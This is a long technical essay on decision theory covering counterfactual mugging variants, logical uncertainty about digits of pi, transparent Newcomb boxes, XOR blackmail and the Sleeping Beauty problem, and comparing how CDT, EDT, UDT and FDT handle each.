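Chris Leong and a LessWrong contributor called cousin_it independently proposed a variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, that avoids the dispute about odds. The predictor asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. One who refuses because she can see how the coin landed will refuse in both cases and get nothing. The comparison doesn't need a probability for heads, and the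 critic who found the other arguments circular accepted this one.

The variant is a strong argument against a general rule of ignoring the side that didn't come up, but a weaker one for paying in the original problem. In the original, a woman who sees tails and refuses ends up $100 richer than one who pays, and the payer's gain on heads counts only in proportion to the probability the prior assigns to heads.

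The chance of being a simulation, which can make CDT recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, can also make it recommend paying here without any retraction. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates the woman and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. If s is her probability of being the simulation, and she cares only about the real woman's money, she should pay under CDT if

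10,000s > 100(1 − s)

which means if s is above 1/101. With one simulation on heads and none on tails, s could reasonably be 1/2. Like the game-show host's choice of door, the predictor's announcement means little until we know when the predictor would have made it. Under this protocol someone hears "tails" however the coin lands, so hearing it is no evidence about the coin. Nesov's story leaves the method of prediction open, though, and this one requires an honest predictor to tell the simulation something false.

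### A coin that could only have landed tails

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, the LessWrong contributor MBlume agreed with paying but asked where the 0.5 comes from. The answer seems obvious for a fair coin, so he replaced the coin with an urn containing one marble, which has been red or blue all along. The predictor has looked and seen that the marble is blue, so it asks the woman for 1,000 units of utility. If the marble had been red, it would have given her 1,000 units, provided she would have paid on blue.

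She has studied the urn for years and changed her mind many times. Other people have run a prediction market on the colour without her knowledge, and the predictor now shows her a graph of its prices. If r is the prior probability of red, paying is worth 1,000r − 1,000(1 − r), so UDT pays only if r is above one half. Suppose she thought red was 70% likely at twenty and 30% likely at forty, and the market's last price implied 55%. Paying is worth 400 units by her estimate at twenty, −400 by her estimate at forty and 100 by the market's estimate.

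One commenter saw nothing special here and said that she should use all the information she has. But she now knows that the marble is blue, so following this advice sets r to zero and she refuses to pay. Someone else replied that the calculation needs a different probability than the usual one, namely the probability of the outcome given only that the coin was thrown, ignoring what she learned by being asked for money.

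The commenter argued that a marble that has sat in an urn for years is as random as a tossed coin to anyone who doesn't know its colour. This answers the worry that a coin can't have a probability of one half if its result was always fixed, but it doesn't settle MBlume's question, because uncertainty depends on what a particular person knows. The woman was never uncertain about Nesov's coin, since she learned of the toss and the result together. An onlooker who had measured the coin's spin might have known before it landed that it would be tails, and would have turned down the deal in advance. So "before the toss" doesn't determine the probability unless we also say whose information we are using.

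The commenter compared the task to avoiding hindsight bias in court. A judge deciding whether a factory took reasonable precautions must estimate the risk of an accident without using the fact that one happened. The judge can estimate the risk as of the day the factory made its decision, but MBlume's woman has years of conflicting opinions and no decision that determines which date to use.

Philosophers of science call a similar difficulty the problem of old evidence. Once a scientist is certain of an observation, conditioning on it again can't raise the probability of a new theory that explains it. To give the theory credit, she has to ask how likely the observation would have seemed to someone who hadn't made it. *Logical Induction* (2016) holds that old evidence should count in favour of a new theory that neatly describes it, and traces the problem to Clark Glymour's 1980 work.

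Nesov's idea of two versions who coordinate gives a partial answer to MBlume. The versions who hear "red" and "blue" should both use whatever they would know in common. If the predictor would have shown them the same graph, they can use the market's last price, and UDT pays. But traders were looking for evidence about the colour of the marble, so the graph might have looked different if the marble had been red. In that case, the graph would also distinguish the two versions, so they would have to ignore it, along with any of their opinions that the colour influenced. The story doesn't describe the red version's past in enough detail to say what they could still use.

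### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor has found that this digit is 8, which is even, so it asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have paid $10,000 to someone who would pay the $100 if the digit were even. Paying is again worth −$100 under a prior that includes the digit's value, but it is worth $4,950 under a prior that gives odd and even equal probability.

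The second prior gives a probability of one half to a false mathematical statement, that the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. This statement contradicts the definition of pi, whereas supposing that a coin landed heads involves no contradiction. In standard probability theory, anything that follows from certainties is also certain. Someone who is sure of the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic must therefore be sure that the digit is 8, even if she hasn't calculated it.

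People don't reason like this. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and expects readers to give each digit a probability of about 1/10, even though mathematicians haven't proved that the digits of pi occur equally often. Five of the ten digits are even, so these readers give "even" a probability of one half. Under cousin_it's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), one commenter objected that no consistent set of probabilities can make the axioms certain and a digit of pi 50% likely to be odd. Another replied that the assignment is consistent with what you know if you haven't worked out the digit.

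Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from her beliefs. The prior for the pi version has to belong to a reasoner with limited time who hasn't yet calculated this digit. That prior must also specify how other facts depend on the digit, which wasn't necessary for the coin.

Suppose the 10,000th digit were 7 instead of 8 and all the others stayed the same. Pi would be smaller by 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Then either every formula for calculating pi would be wrong, or some step of arithmetic in the calculation would be, and whoever writes the prior has to choose which. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction, including that people who pay receive a billion dollars. The prior also has to keep some mathematics intact, such as the fact that 10,000 is greater than 100, or there will be nothing to calculate with.

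Nesov avoids the contradiction by altering the agent instead of the mathematics. We can treat her decision procedure as a program that calls a subroutine to find out whether the digit is odd. The predictor replaces that call with the opposite answer and runs the rest of the program unchanged. The altered program differs from hers but is consistent.

He also suggests treating the position of the digit as random. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so a predictor who tossed a coin to choose between these positions would have reproduced the original problem, and the prior would not have to give any probability to a false mathematical statement. We would then have to decide which positions the predictor might have chosen. Seven of the first ten decimals are odd, so the probability of "odd" is 0.7 if it chose at random from those. With $10,000 against $100, changing the probability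 from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't affect the advice, but with equal stakes, as in MBlume's urn, it turns an even bet into a favourable one.

### Why a remote digit is more convincing

Dai asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the predictor replaced "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "the smallest non-negative integer", or just "0". The predictor would ask for $100 because 0 is even, and say it would have paid $10,000 if 0 had been odd. If Nesov would refuse, Dai wanted to know what was special about the digit of pi, and if he would pay, how anyone could work out what happens when 0 is odd.

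Dai then concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. The predictor's answer would depend on its programming, and an agent that knew the details could rewrite its own program to get the money. There is an objective answer to what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was different, because we can give its program that input and see what it does. Dai therefore considered the pi problem well defined only if the agent receives the digit as an observation.

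Nesov replied that a digit of pi and the parity of 0 differ in degree. A coin's result enters the agent's mind at a single point. Everything she knows about the 10,000th digit of pi comes from a single calculation, so we can still find where to change it. Whether 1 is even affects far more of what she knows, and changing it would be hard and not at all intuitive. He still expected the idea to extend to such facts.

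The first digit of pi shows what he meant. A circle one metre across fits inside a square with one-metre sides, whose perimeter is four metres. If pi began with a 4, the circle's circumference would be at least as long as the square's perimeter. Imagining this would require giving up a good deal of geometry, whereas no measurement anyone could make depends on the 10,000th decimal.

Using a remote digit also means that readers don't have to pretend to be ignorant. Hardly anyone who reads Nesov's problem knows the 10,000th digit, so the reader's own probability is already one half. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* tried to make the idea precise using proof lengths. The predictor could suppose that the digit was even, look for the shortest proof that the agent would then pay and the shortest proof that it wouldn't, and believe whichever was shorter. This works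 if proving things about the agent is easier than proving what the digit is. If the fact is as simple as 1 = 1, even someone planning in advance would have known it and had no reason to accept the deal.

### After she has calculated the digit

Suppose the woman doesn't know the digit when she first hears about the deal, but calculates it before she has to pay. Cousin_it argued in 2012 that she should still pay. He imagined an AI writing a program that will face the predictor in its place. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks odd and even are equally likely will take the bet, so it will write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. Cousin_it called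 this conclusion "pretty startling", because it seems to commit the program to an unchanging prior over mathematics and to helping copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* had raised the question with two agents, one wanting only paperclips and the other only staples. A predictor has found that the millionth digit of pi is odd and has therefore put the paperclip agent in charge of a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple agent would have controlled a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing to swap control, because an even chance of 10²⁰ is better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. The paperclip agent has now checked the digit, and the staple agent asks it to hand over control. Dai wondered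 how far this reasoning should go, and whether we should also honour deals we would have made if we hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

Nesov had leaned towards paying in the pi problem in 2009, but now said that he would keep the money. He reasoned that two versions of an agent who hear different results of a coin toss have to set the result aside, whereas both can calculate the same digit of pi, so both may use it. Dai asked whether, before calculating the digit, the paperclip agent would want to replace itself with one that hands over control. Nesov changed his mind more than once and finally said that he was confused and didn't know how to decide such problems.

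*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the same conflict. An agent that can't calculate the digit should pay, and one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse, but the first agent would never choose to build the second. The notes suggest that a capable agent should inherit its prior over mathematics from its less capable creators and keep it. The agent should still calculate digits when that is useful. For example, if it can choose either side of an even-money $100 bet on whether a digit is odd or even, calculating first wins $100 for certain, while guessing gains nothing on average.

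To build such a prior, the notes give a weight to each of two theories, ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of them is inconsistent, so it can prove anything. The method therefore samples valid proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and uses their conclusions to estimate the result of running a program. An absurd conclusion should have little effect on the estimate if its proof requires a long calculation of the digit. This also suggests why an early digit works badly. In arithmetic plus "the first digit of pi is 4", the contradiction has a short proof, so absurd conclusions do too. The notes claim success only "given a suitable prior", so someone still has to choose the theories and their weights. With Nesov's payoffs, the agent pays if the theory with an odd digit has more than 1/101 of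 the weight.

Later work on UDT and its relatives treated the problem of false mathematical suppositions more generally. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes evaluating a policy under UDT as conditioning on the statement that the agent's program outputs that policy. The statement is logically false for every policy except the one the program actually outputs. The paper concluded that a satisfactory version of UDT needed a better understanding of such suppositions, and that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed yet.

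*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and notes that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The comparison suits a digit nobody has calculated, because the conjecture is also unresolved, but it helps less when the agent has already calculated the digit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which tries to get the benefits of FDT from ordinary Bayesian inference, still describes logical counterfactuals as "yet-to-be-formalized".

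There has been more progress on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* describes a procedure that does this and revises its probabilities as it computes. For the pi problem, it could supply a prior from an early stage, when "odd" is about 50% likely, or from a late one, when "odd" is close to impossible. UDT pays with the early prior and refuses with the late one, so somebody has to choose which stage to use. One of the paper's aims is that a reasoner should work on a claim only until the right decision becomes clear. That doesn't settle the choice in Nesov's problem, because paying looks clearly right before the reasoner starts the calculation and refusing looks clearly right once it is finished.

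## Transparent boxes and a blackmail letter: when the policy changes what is observed

In counterfactual mugging, the woman's policy affects how much she gains or loses, but her chance of hearing "tails" is one half whatever her policy is. In the two problems below, a predictor decides what to show her by forecasting how she would respond to it. The probability of her observation therefore depends on her policy, so we have to specify the policy before we can write that probability down.

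### Three rules for filling the box

*Functional Decision Theory* credits Gary Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the woman sees whether Box B contains the million before she chooses.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a demon who puts the million in Box B if she has predicted that the participant one-boxes. This wording is clear enough when Box B is opaque, because the participant then has only one situation to respond to. When the boxes are transparent, the participant could see Box B either full or empty. A policy specifies a choice for each case, so there are four policies, and the wording fits at least three rules for when the demon fills the box.

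Under the full-box rule, the predictor fills Box B if she would take one box on seeing it full. Under the either-way rule, it fills Box B if she would take one box whatever she saw. Under the matching rule, it forecasts the act she will actually perform, fills Box B if that act is taking one box, and has to be right. *Functional Decision Theory* explicitly adopts the full-box rule. With a perfect predictor, she gets:

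| Her policy | Full-box rule | Either-way rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $0 | $0 | no correct forecast |
| Both whatever she sees | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Now suppose that one time in a hundred the predictor does the opposite of what its rule requires. Her average payoffs become:

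| Her policy | Full-box rule | Either-way rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $990,010 or $10,990 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 | $10,010 | no correct forecast |
| Both whatever she sees | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

UDT's advice to someone looking at an empty box depends on the rule. Under the full-box rule she should take both boxes, because what she would do on seeing an empty box doesn't affect the forecast, and taking the $1,000 from Box A adds $10 to her average payoff. Under the either-way rule she should leave the $1,000 and get nothing, because a policy of taking it would cost her $979,010 on average.

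If she doesn't know which of these two rules applies, the stakes are so lopsided that a tiny doubt is enough. Let m be the prior probability of the either-way rule, and let the full-box rule have the rest. Always taking one box is then better than taking both when Box B is empty if

979,020m > 10

which is true whenever m is above about one in 98,000. A reader who finds it absurd to walk away with an empty box has to be almost certain that the predictor uses the full-box rule.

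### The policy that no forecast fits

Unlike the other rules, the matching rule doesn't always determine which forecast the predictor will make. The woman learns the forecast by looking at Box B, and her policy then determines what she does. The forecast is correct only if her policy responds to it with the predicted act. If she always does the same thing, exactly one forecast is correct. If she takes one box when Box B is full and both when it's empty, either forecast would be correct. *Counterfactual Strategies*, a LessWrong post, warns of this situation when it says that readers who haven't committed themselves to taking a visibly empty box can "self-consistently" receive less money.

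If she takes both boxes when Box B is full and one when it's empty, neither forecast is correct. A forecast of one-boxing fills the box, so she takes both. A forecast of two-boxing leaves it empty, so she takes one.

Allowing the predictor a few mistakes doesn't help. This woman makes every forecast wrong and the woman who follows the forecast makes every forecast right, so neither can face a predictor who matches its players' acts 99% of the time. Stipulating that figure under the matching rule therefore rules out two of the four policies, which the storyteller probably didn't intend.

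In the discussion of *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, someone points out that perfect predictors who reveal something about their forecasts are often impossible, since the person can do the opposite. The full-box rule avoids this problem because the predictor only has to forecast what the person would do on seeing the box full. A contrary woman would take both boxes if she saw it full, so the predictor correctly forecasts this and leaves it empty, even though she then takes only the empty box.

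### What to do with a visible million

Suppose the predictor uses the full-box rule with a 1% error rate, and the woman sees a full box. EDT and CDT both condition on what she sees, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Both procedures therefore recommend taking two boxes, and they do the same when the box is empty. These recommendations don't depend on the predictor's rule or accuracy.

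UDT compares the policies in the table and recommends leaving the $1,000. This answer depends on the choice of states. If the states are "Box B is full" and "Box B is empty", each with a fixed probability, taking both boxes gains her an extra $1,000 in each state, so UDT recommends it. The states that work are "the predictor follows its rule", with probability 0.99, and "the predictor does the opposite", with probability 0.01. These probabilities don't depend on her policy, and the state and her policy together determine what is in the box.

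*Functional Decision Theory* gets the same result by supposing that her decision procedure gives a different output on seeing a full box. If q is the probability that she would take both on seeing an empty one, the two options are worth

EU(one box on full) = 990,000 + 10q

EU(both on full) = 10,010 + 990q

so taking one box is better for every q. As she looks at the million and considers taking both boxes, she is to imagine that Box B would probably have been empty.

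Yudkowsky and Soares defend this advice partly by appealing to the value of information. An EDT agent takes one box when Box B is opaque and averages $990,000, but takes both when she can see inside and averages $11,000. If the predictor takes blindfolds into account, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for one. They find it alarming that someone could expect to suffer from learning a true and relevant fact. They also point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her later, and many people think the traveller should pay.

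An agent can't always avoid learning the prediction. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) lists as an open problem the case of an agent with far more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can work out the forecast by simulation, so even an opaque box is in effect transparent. The predictor can foresee that the agent will do this and then take both boxes, so it leaves Box B empty. One commenter asked whether UDT wouldn't still take only Box B, even after calculating that the box was empty. Cousin_it replied that existing versions couldn't find a proof that doing so would affect the forecast. Dai, commenting thirteen years later, still considered the problem unsolved. He explained that when the version of UDT in question chooses a policy, it ignores what it has seen but not what it has calculated, which is the same difficulty as with the digit of pi.

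Schwarz disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. If two people both see a full box, the one who follows CDT leaves with $1,000 more than the one who follows FDT, and the same is true if both see an empty box. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count their higher chance of finding the box full. Schwarz accepts that counting this is reasonable, and says it is what an engineer designing an agent would care about. But he doesn't think it determines what someone already standing in front of the boxes should do.

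He also asks why the agent has to suppose something mathematically false about her decision procedure. She could suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this situation. Such agents are possible, so supposing this involves no contradiction, and it is enough to fill in the tables above.

In one of his examples, the agent's existence depends on her policy. She is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that parenthood would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, she might never have been born, so under FDT she should have a child.

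The reader has to supply a probability for "might". Suppose she values a childless life at 100, life as a parent at 20 and never existing at 0. Let c be the probability that her father used the same procedure as she does and so made the same decision, and suppose that otherwise he would have had a child regardless of her policy. A policy of having a child is worth 20, and a policy of remaining childless is worth 100(1 − c), so FDT recommends having a child only if c is above 0.8. Even then, it does so only if the prior leaves out the fact that she exists, which I suspect few people could bring themselves to doubt.

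### Seeing something with probability zero

With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, nobody sees a full box and takes both. Calculating EDT's value for this act requires dividing by its probability, which is zero, so the value is undefined.

The version of EDT in *Functional Decision Theory* ignores acts with probability zero. If the predictor is perfect, the woman who sees the full box takes Box B alone, because it's the only option left to consider. But if the predictor makes even one mistake in a million, she can condition on taking both boxes, which turns out to be worth $1,000 more. EDT's recommendation therefore switches abruptly when the error rate rises from zero, while the values in UDT's table hardly change.

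CDT conditions on the observation, though not on the act. If the woman is certain that she would take both boxes from a perfect predictor, she is certain that she won't see a full box. If she does see one, her posterior is undefined. UDT avoids this problem because its formula never divides by the probability of an observation.

A small error rate is the usual repair, and *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* treats the transparent version and a slightly noisy version as separate problems. But the reader also has to decide who makes the error. Suppose that the predictor errs with probability e, and that an empty box looks full to the woman with probability d. If she takes both boxes on seeing what looks like a full one, the probability that it really is full is

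e / (e + (1 − e)d)

If the predictor is perfect, e and this probability are both 0. EDT then recommends taking one box, because taking both would mean that she had seen the contents incorrectly. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and her eyesight is perfect, EDT recommends taking both. With the same predictor but slightly unreliable eyesight, it recommends taking one box once d exceeds about one in 99,000. People who add "a little noise" to the story rarely specify whether any of it affects her eyesight.

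Adding noise to the agent's own behaviour can cause worse problems. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, also from *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes she almost always takes the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray has probably hit her, so the expected value of that act under EDT is about −$900, and EDT recommends taking the $1. The noise makes the conditional probability well defined, but it also determines the answer, because she takes the $100 only when the noise makes her.

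The other repair is to have the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to an input, whether or not she ever receives it, as Dai proposed for the digit of pi. The policy "take both if full" then has a definite meaning even if the real agent never sees the box full.

If the predictor actually runs the program, however, seeing a full box no longer has probability zero for an agent who takes both boxes, because the copy sees one. Under the full-box rule, the predictor only needs to show the copy a full box, so an agent who sees an empty box can infer that she is real. Under the either-way rule, the predictor may have to show the copy a full box and an empty one. As in the opaque version, a small chance of being the copy can persuade a follower of CDT to take one box. Under the either-way rule, this could apply even when she sees that the box is empty.

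### A letter about termites

EDT and CDT agree about the transparent boxes, but they disagree about a problem called XOR blackmail. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

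- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

She receives the letter, which explains this rule. (In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The predictor forecasts what she would do if she received the letter, so it can make forecasts even about people who never receive one.

The original leaves the probability of termites open. Suppose that it's 1%, and that the predictor is perfect.

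| Her policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter; loses $1,000,000 | no letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers receive the letter 99% of the time and refusers 1% of the time. Both kinds of homeowner have termites equally often, so the only effect of being a payer is to lose an extra $990 on average. UDT therefore refuses. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* deducts the $1,000 from payers even when no letter comes, which would make their loss $11,000, but the recommendation is the same.)

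EDT first conditions on her having received the letter. Given that, if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Under EDT, she should therefore pay. CDT holds the probability of termites fixed, because paying can't affect whether termites are already in the walls. Whatever that probability is, paying makes her $1,000 poorer, so under CDT she should refuse.

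None of the three procedures uses the 1% probability of termites, so it doesn't matter whether that figure already takes the rumour into account. EDT uses only the fact that the letter is true, and CDT uses only the fact that paying doesn't affect the termites. UDT uses the rule for sending the letter and the fact that her policy doesn't affect the termites.

A neighbour who saw the letter arrive would need both the 1% and the probability r that the homeowner is a payer. For the neighbour,

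P(termites | letter) = 0.01(1 − r) / (0.01(1 − r) + 0.99r)

This is 1% if r is one half and 50% if r is 1%, so whether the letter is alarming or reassuring depends on who has received it.

The EDT calculation does depend on the base rate if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the base rate is 1% and the predictor forecasts her response correctly 99% of the time. If she gets the letter and refuses, the chance of termites is 50%. If she pays, it is about one in 9,800. Paying has an expected loss of about $1,100, compared with $500,000 for refusing, so EDT still recommends paying. With these stakes and this base rate, it does so whenever the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time. UDT recommends refusing at any accuracy, because a policy of paying can only lose her money.

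### Recipients and homeowners

Among homeowners who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, as a defender of EDT can point out, but this is because the predictor sends it only to payers without termites and refusers with them. Of 10,000 payers, 9,900 get the letter and send $1,000 each, while the other 100 have termites and get no letter. Of 10,000 refusers, only the 100 with termites get the letter. Since each house with termites loses its owner $1,000,000, the payers lose $109.9 million in total and the refusers lose $100 million.

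The choice between counting recipients and counting everyone is the one Schwarz raised about the transparent boxes. Among people who see a full box, those who take both do better by $1,000, but among all players those who would take one do better. CDT gives neither comparison its way in both problems:

| | On seeing a full box | On receiving the letter |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | take both | pay |
| CDT | take both | refuse |
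| UDT | take one | refuse |

The tickle defence sometimes rescues EDT in the smoking lesion, but it doesn't work against the blackmail letter. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that an EDT agent pays even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, and even if she already expects to pay. The correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, so introspection doesn't remove it. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, in which case she can't evaluate it. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise a theory that works only once someone else has identified the right act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

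The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it advises people to act so as to receive good news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but don't think Newcomb's problem supports it, as Lewis did. FDT also recommends one-boxing, and nobody accuses it of managing the news. The termite letter is better evidence, because EDT recommends paying while FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

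A small change in the rule for sending letters can matter to someone who doesn't receive one. In Yudkowsky's retelling, *Termite dilemma*, the predictor promises only that its letters are true. It writes to followers of EDT who have no termites and can afford to pay, and it may write to some refusers with termites to look credible. Suppose it writes to one in ten refusers with termites. A refuser who gets no letter then has a 0.9% chance of termites, whereas under the original rule the chance would be zero. If an inspection costs $500 and catching termites early saves $100,000, she should have the house inspected in Yudkowsky's version but not in the original.

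Yudkowsky also objects to the name, because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor hasn't threatened to do anything to the house. This difference matters for UDT. *Functional Decision Theory* also describes a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after forecasting that she would pay. A payer always loses $1,000. A refuser usually hears nothing, but loses $1,000,000 if the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay.

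If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and the victim should refuse, even after receiving the demand. If it happens 0.11% of the time, refusing costs $1,100 on average and she should pay. Under EDT and CDT, she should pay in both cases, because the program is already running. With the termite letter, paying is not worthwhile under UDT at any error rate, because her policy doesn't affect the damage the termites do.

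## Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver: turning awakenings into states

The next two problems have no predictor, and their stories give the odds of every chance event. They are difficult because the agent loses track of time. She can face the same situation twice in one course of events, so the modeler has to decide whether a state should specify which occasion it is.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget this, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the arrangement but can't tell one awakening from another. When she wakes up, what probability should she give to heads? The philosopher Adam Elga made the problem famous in 2000, when he re-examined a case from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the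 Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

### Two states or three

The question is about the coin, so the simplest set of states is heads and tails, each with prior probability 1/2. Beauty was certain to wake up whichever way the coin landed, so waking up favours neither state and her posterior for heads is still 1/2. David Lewis defended this answer in 2001.

Elga includes the day in the state, which gives three states. Each is what philosophers call a centred world, a possibility that specifies the agent's own place and time. Someone who answers 1/2 can use the same three states by dividing the probability of tails between the two days.

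| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Elga argues for his row in two steps. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to favor one day over the other when she wakes, so the two tails states are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails should also be equally likely, because the experimenters don't need the result until Tuesday and could toss the coin on Monday night. All three states must then have the same probability.

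With Lewis's row, conditioning on its being Monday raises her probability of heads to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. This is odd, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis accepted the result and held that learning that it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, namely that she isn't in it yet.

Elga's reasoning has an odd consequence too. Joseph Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (first version 2004), supposes that heads has probability 0.99 and that the experimenters wake Beauty 9,900 times if the coin lands tails. On Sunday she is almost certain of heads. By Elga's reasoning, she should be 99% sure of tails when she wakes up, even though she knew she would wake up. A defender can point out that in 100 such experiments, about 99 awakenings would follow heads and 9,900 would follow tails.

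Berry Groisman argued that the two answers belong to different experiments. If a machine puts one white ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads, and two red balls whenever it lands tails, half of the tosses add a white ball, but only a third of the balls are white. Similarly, the answer is 1/2 if Beauty's question is about tossing the coin and 1/3 if it is about drawing an awakening, which explains why both answers seem obvious. But nobody draws Beauty's awakening from a box. She wakes up and asks about one toss, and someone who thinks this is a single clear question will not accept that it has two answers.

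### Conditioning without a clock

Halpern asks how conditioning should work for an agent who doesn't know what time it is. He distinguishes runs, which are complete courses of events, from points, which are moments within a run. The Sleeping Beauty story gives probabilities for the two runs, heads and tails, but Beauty needs probabilities for the three points at which she might be awake.

An agent who always knows the time never faces this problem. At most one point in each run fits what she observes, so the point inherits the probability of its run. In the tails run, two points fit what Beauty observes. Halpern considers two ways to extend the ordinary method:

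- The run rule conditions on the runs that contain an awakening like hers, and then divides each run's probability among its awakenings.
- The awakening rule gives every awakening the full probability of its run, and then rescales so that the total is 1.

If the coin lands heads with probability β, the run rule assigns heads probability β and the awakening rule assigns it β / (2 − β). With a fair coin, these are 1/2 and 1/3. The rules agree whenever every run has the same number of points that the agent can't tell apart, which is why the umbrella problem didn't require choosing between them.

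The difficulty can arise without forgetting. Halpern describes an agent who never forgets but doesn't notice time passing. Someone tells her that the experiment is over after one round if the coin landed heads, and after two if it landed tails. While she waits, she is in the same position as Beauty.

Halpern also objects to Elga's step about Monday. He agrees that Beauty should consider heads and tails equally likely if someone tells her it is Monday. But Elga uses the same figure for her probability of heads on the supposition that it is Monday, when nobody has told her the day. Halpern adds runs in which the experimenters announce the day on Monday, with the same probability whichever way the coin lands. When she hears the announcement, each run has one awakening that fits, so both rules give heads 1/2. When she doesn't hear it, the run rule (splitting tails evenly between its awakenings)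 gives heads 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday. Someone who answers 1/2 can therefore avoid Lewis's odd forecast by including the possibility of an announcement in the model.

According to Halpern, she also gives heads probability 1/2 when she hears no announcement. This is only approximately right, and only if announcements are rare. After tails, she has a silent awakening on Tuesday even if the experimenters announced the day on Monday, so silence is evidence for tails. Halpern's rule gives heads probability (1 − a) / (2 − a), which is 1/3 when a is 1/2. If the experimenters might speak, she needs to know their protocol, as the player in Monty Hall needs to know the host's.

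Halpern finds some support for the run rule in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that your probability for something now should lie within the range of probabilities you might have for it later. The awakening rule violates this principle, because Beauty gives heads 1/2 on Sunday although she knows she will give it 1/3 on Monday. A defender of 1/3 can reply that the principle suits people who keep track of time. Beauty knows what day it is on Sunday but not on Monday, so she has lost information and gained none. Halpern regards both rules as reasonable and concludes that people have poor intuitions about such cases.

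### A ticket that pays on tails

Suppose that at every awakening the experimenters offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She values money in proportion to its amount. Since she can't distinguish the awakenings, she will either buy at all of them or refuse at all of them, leaving aside the option of choosing at random. If the price is x and every purchase counts, a policy of buying is worth

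½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she breaks even at a price of 2/3. If the experimenters honour only one purchase per experiment, buying is worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

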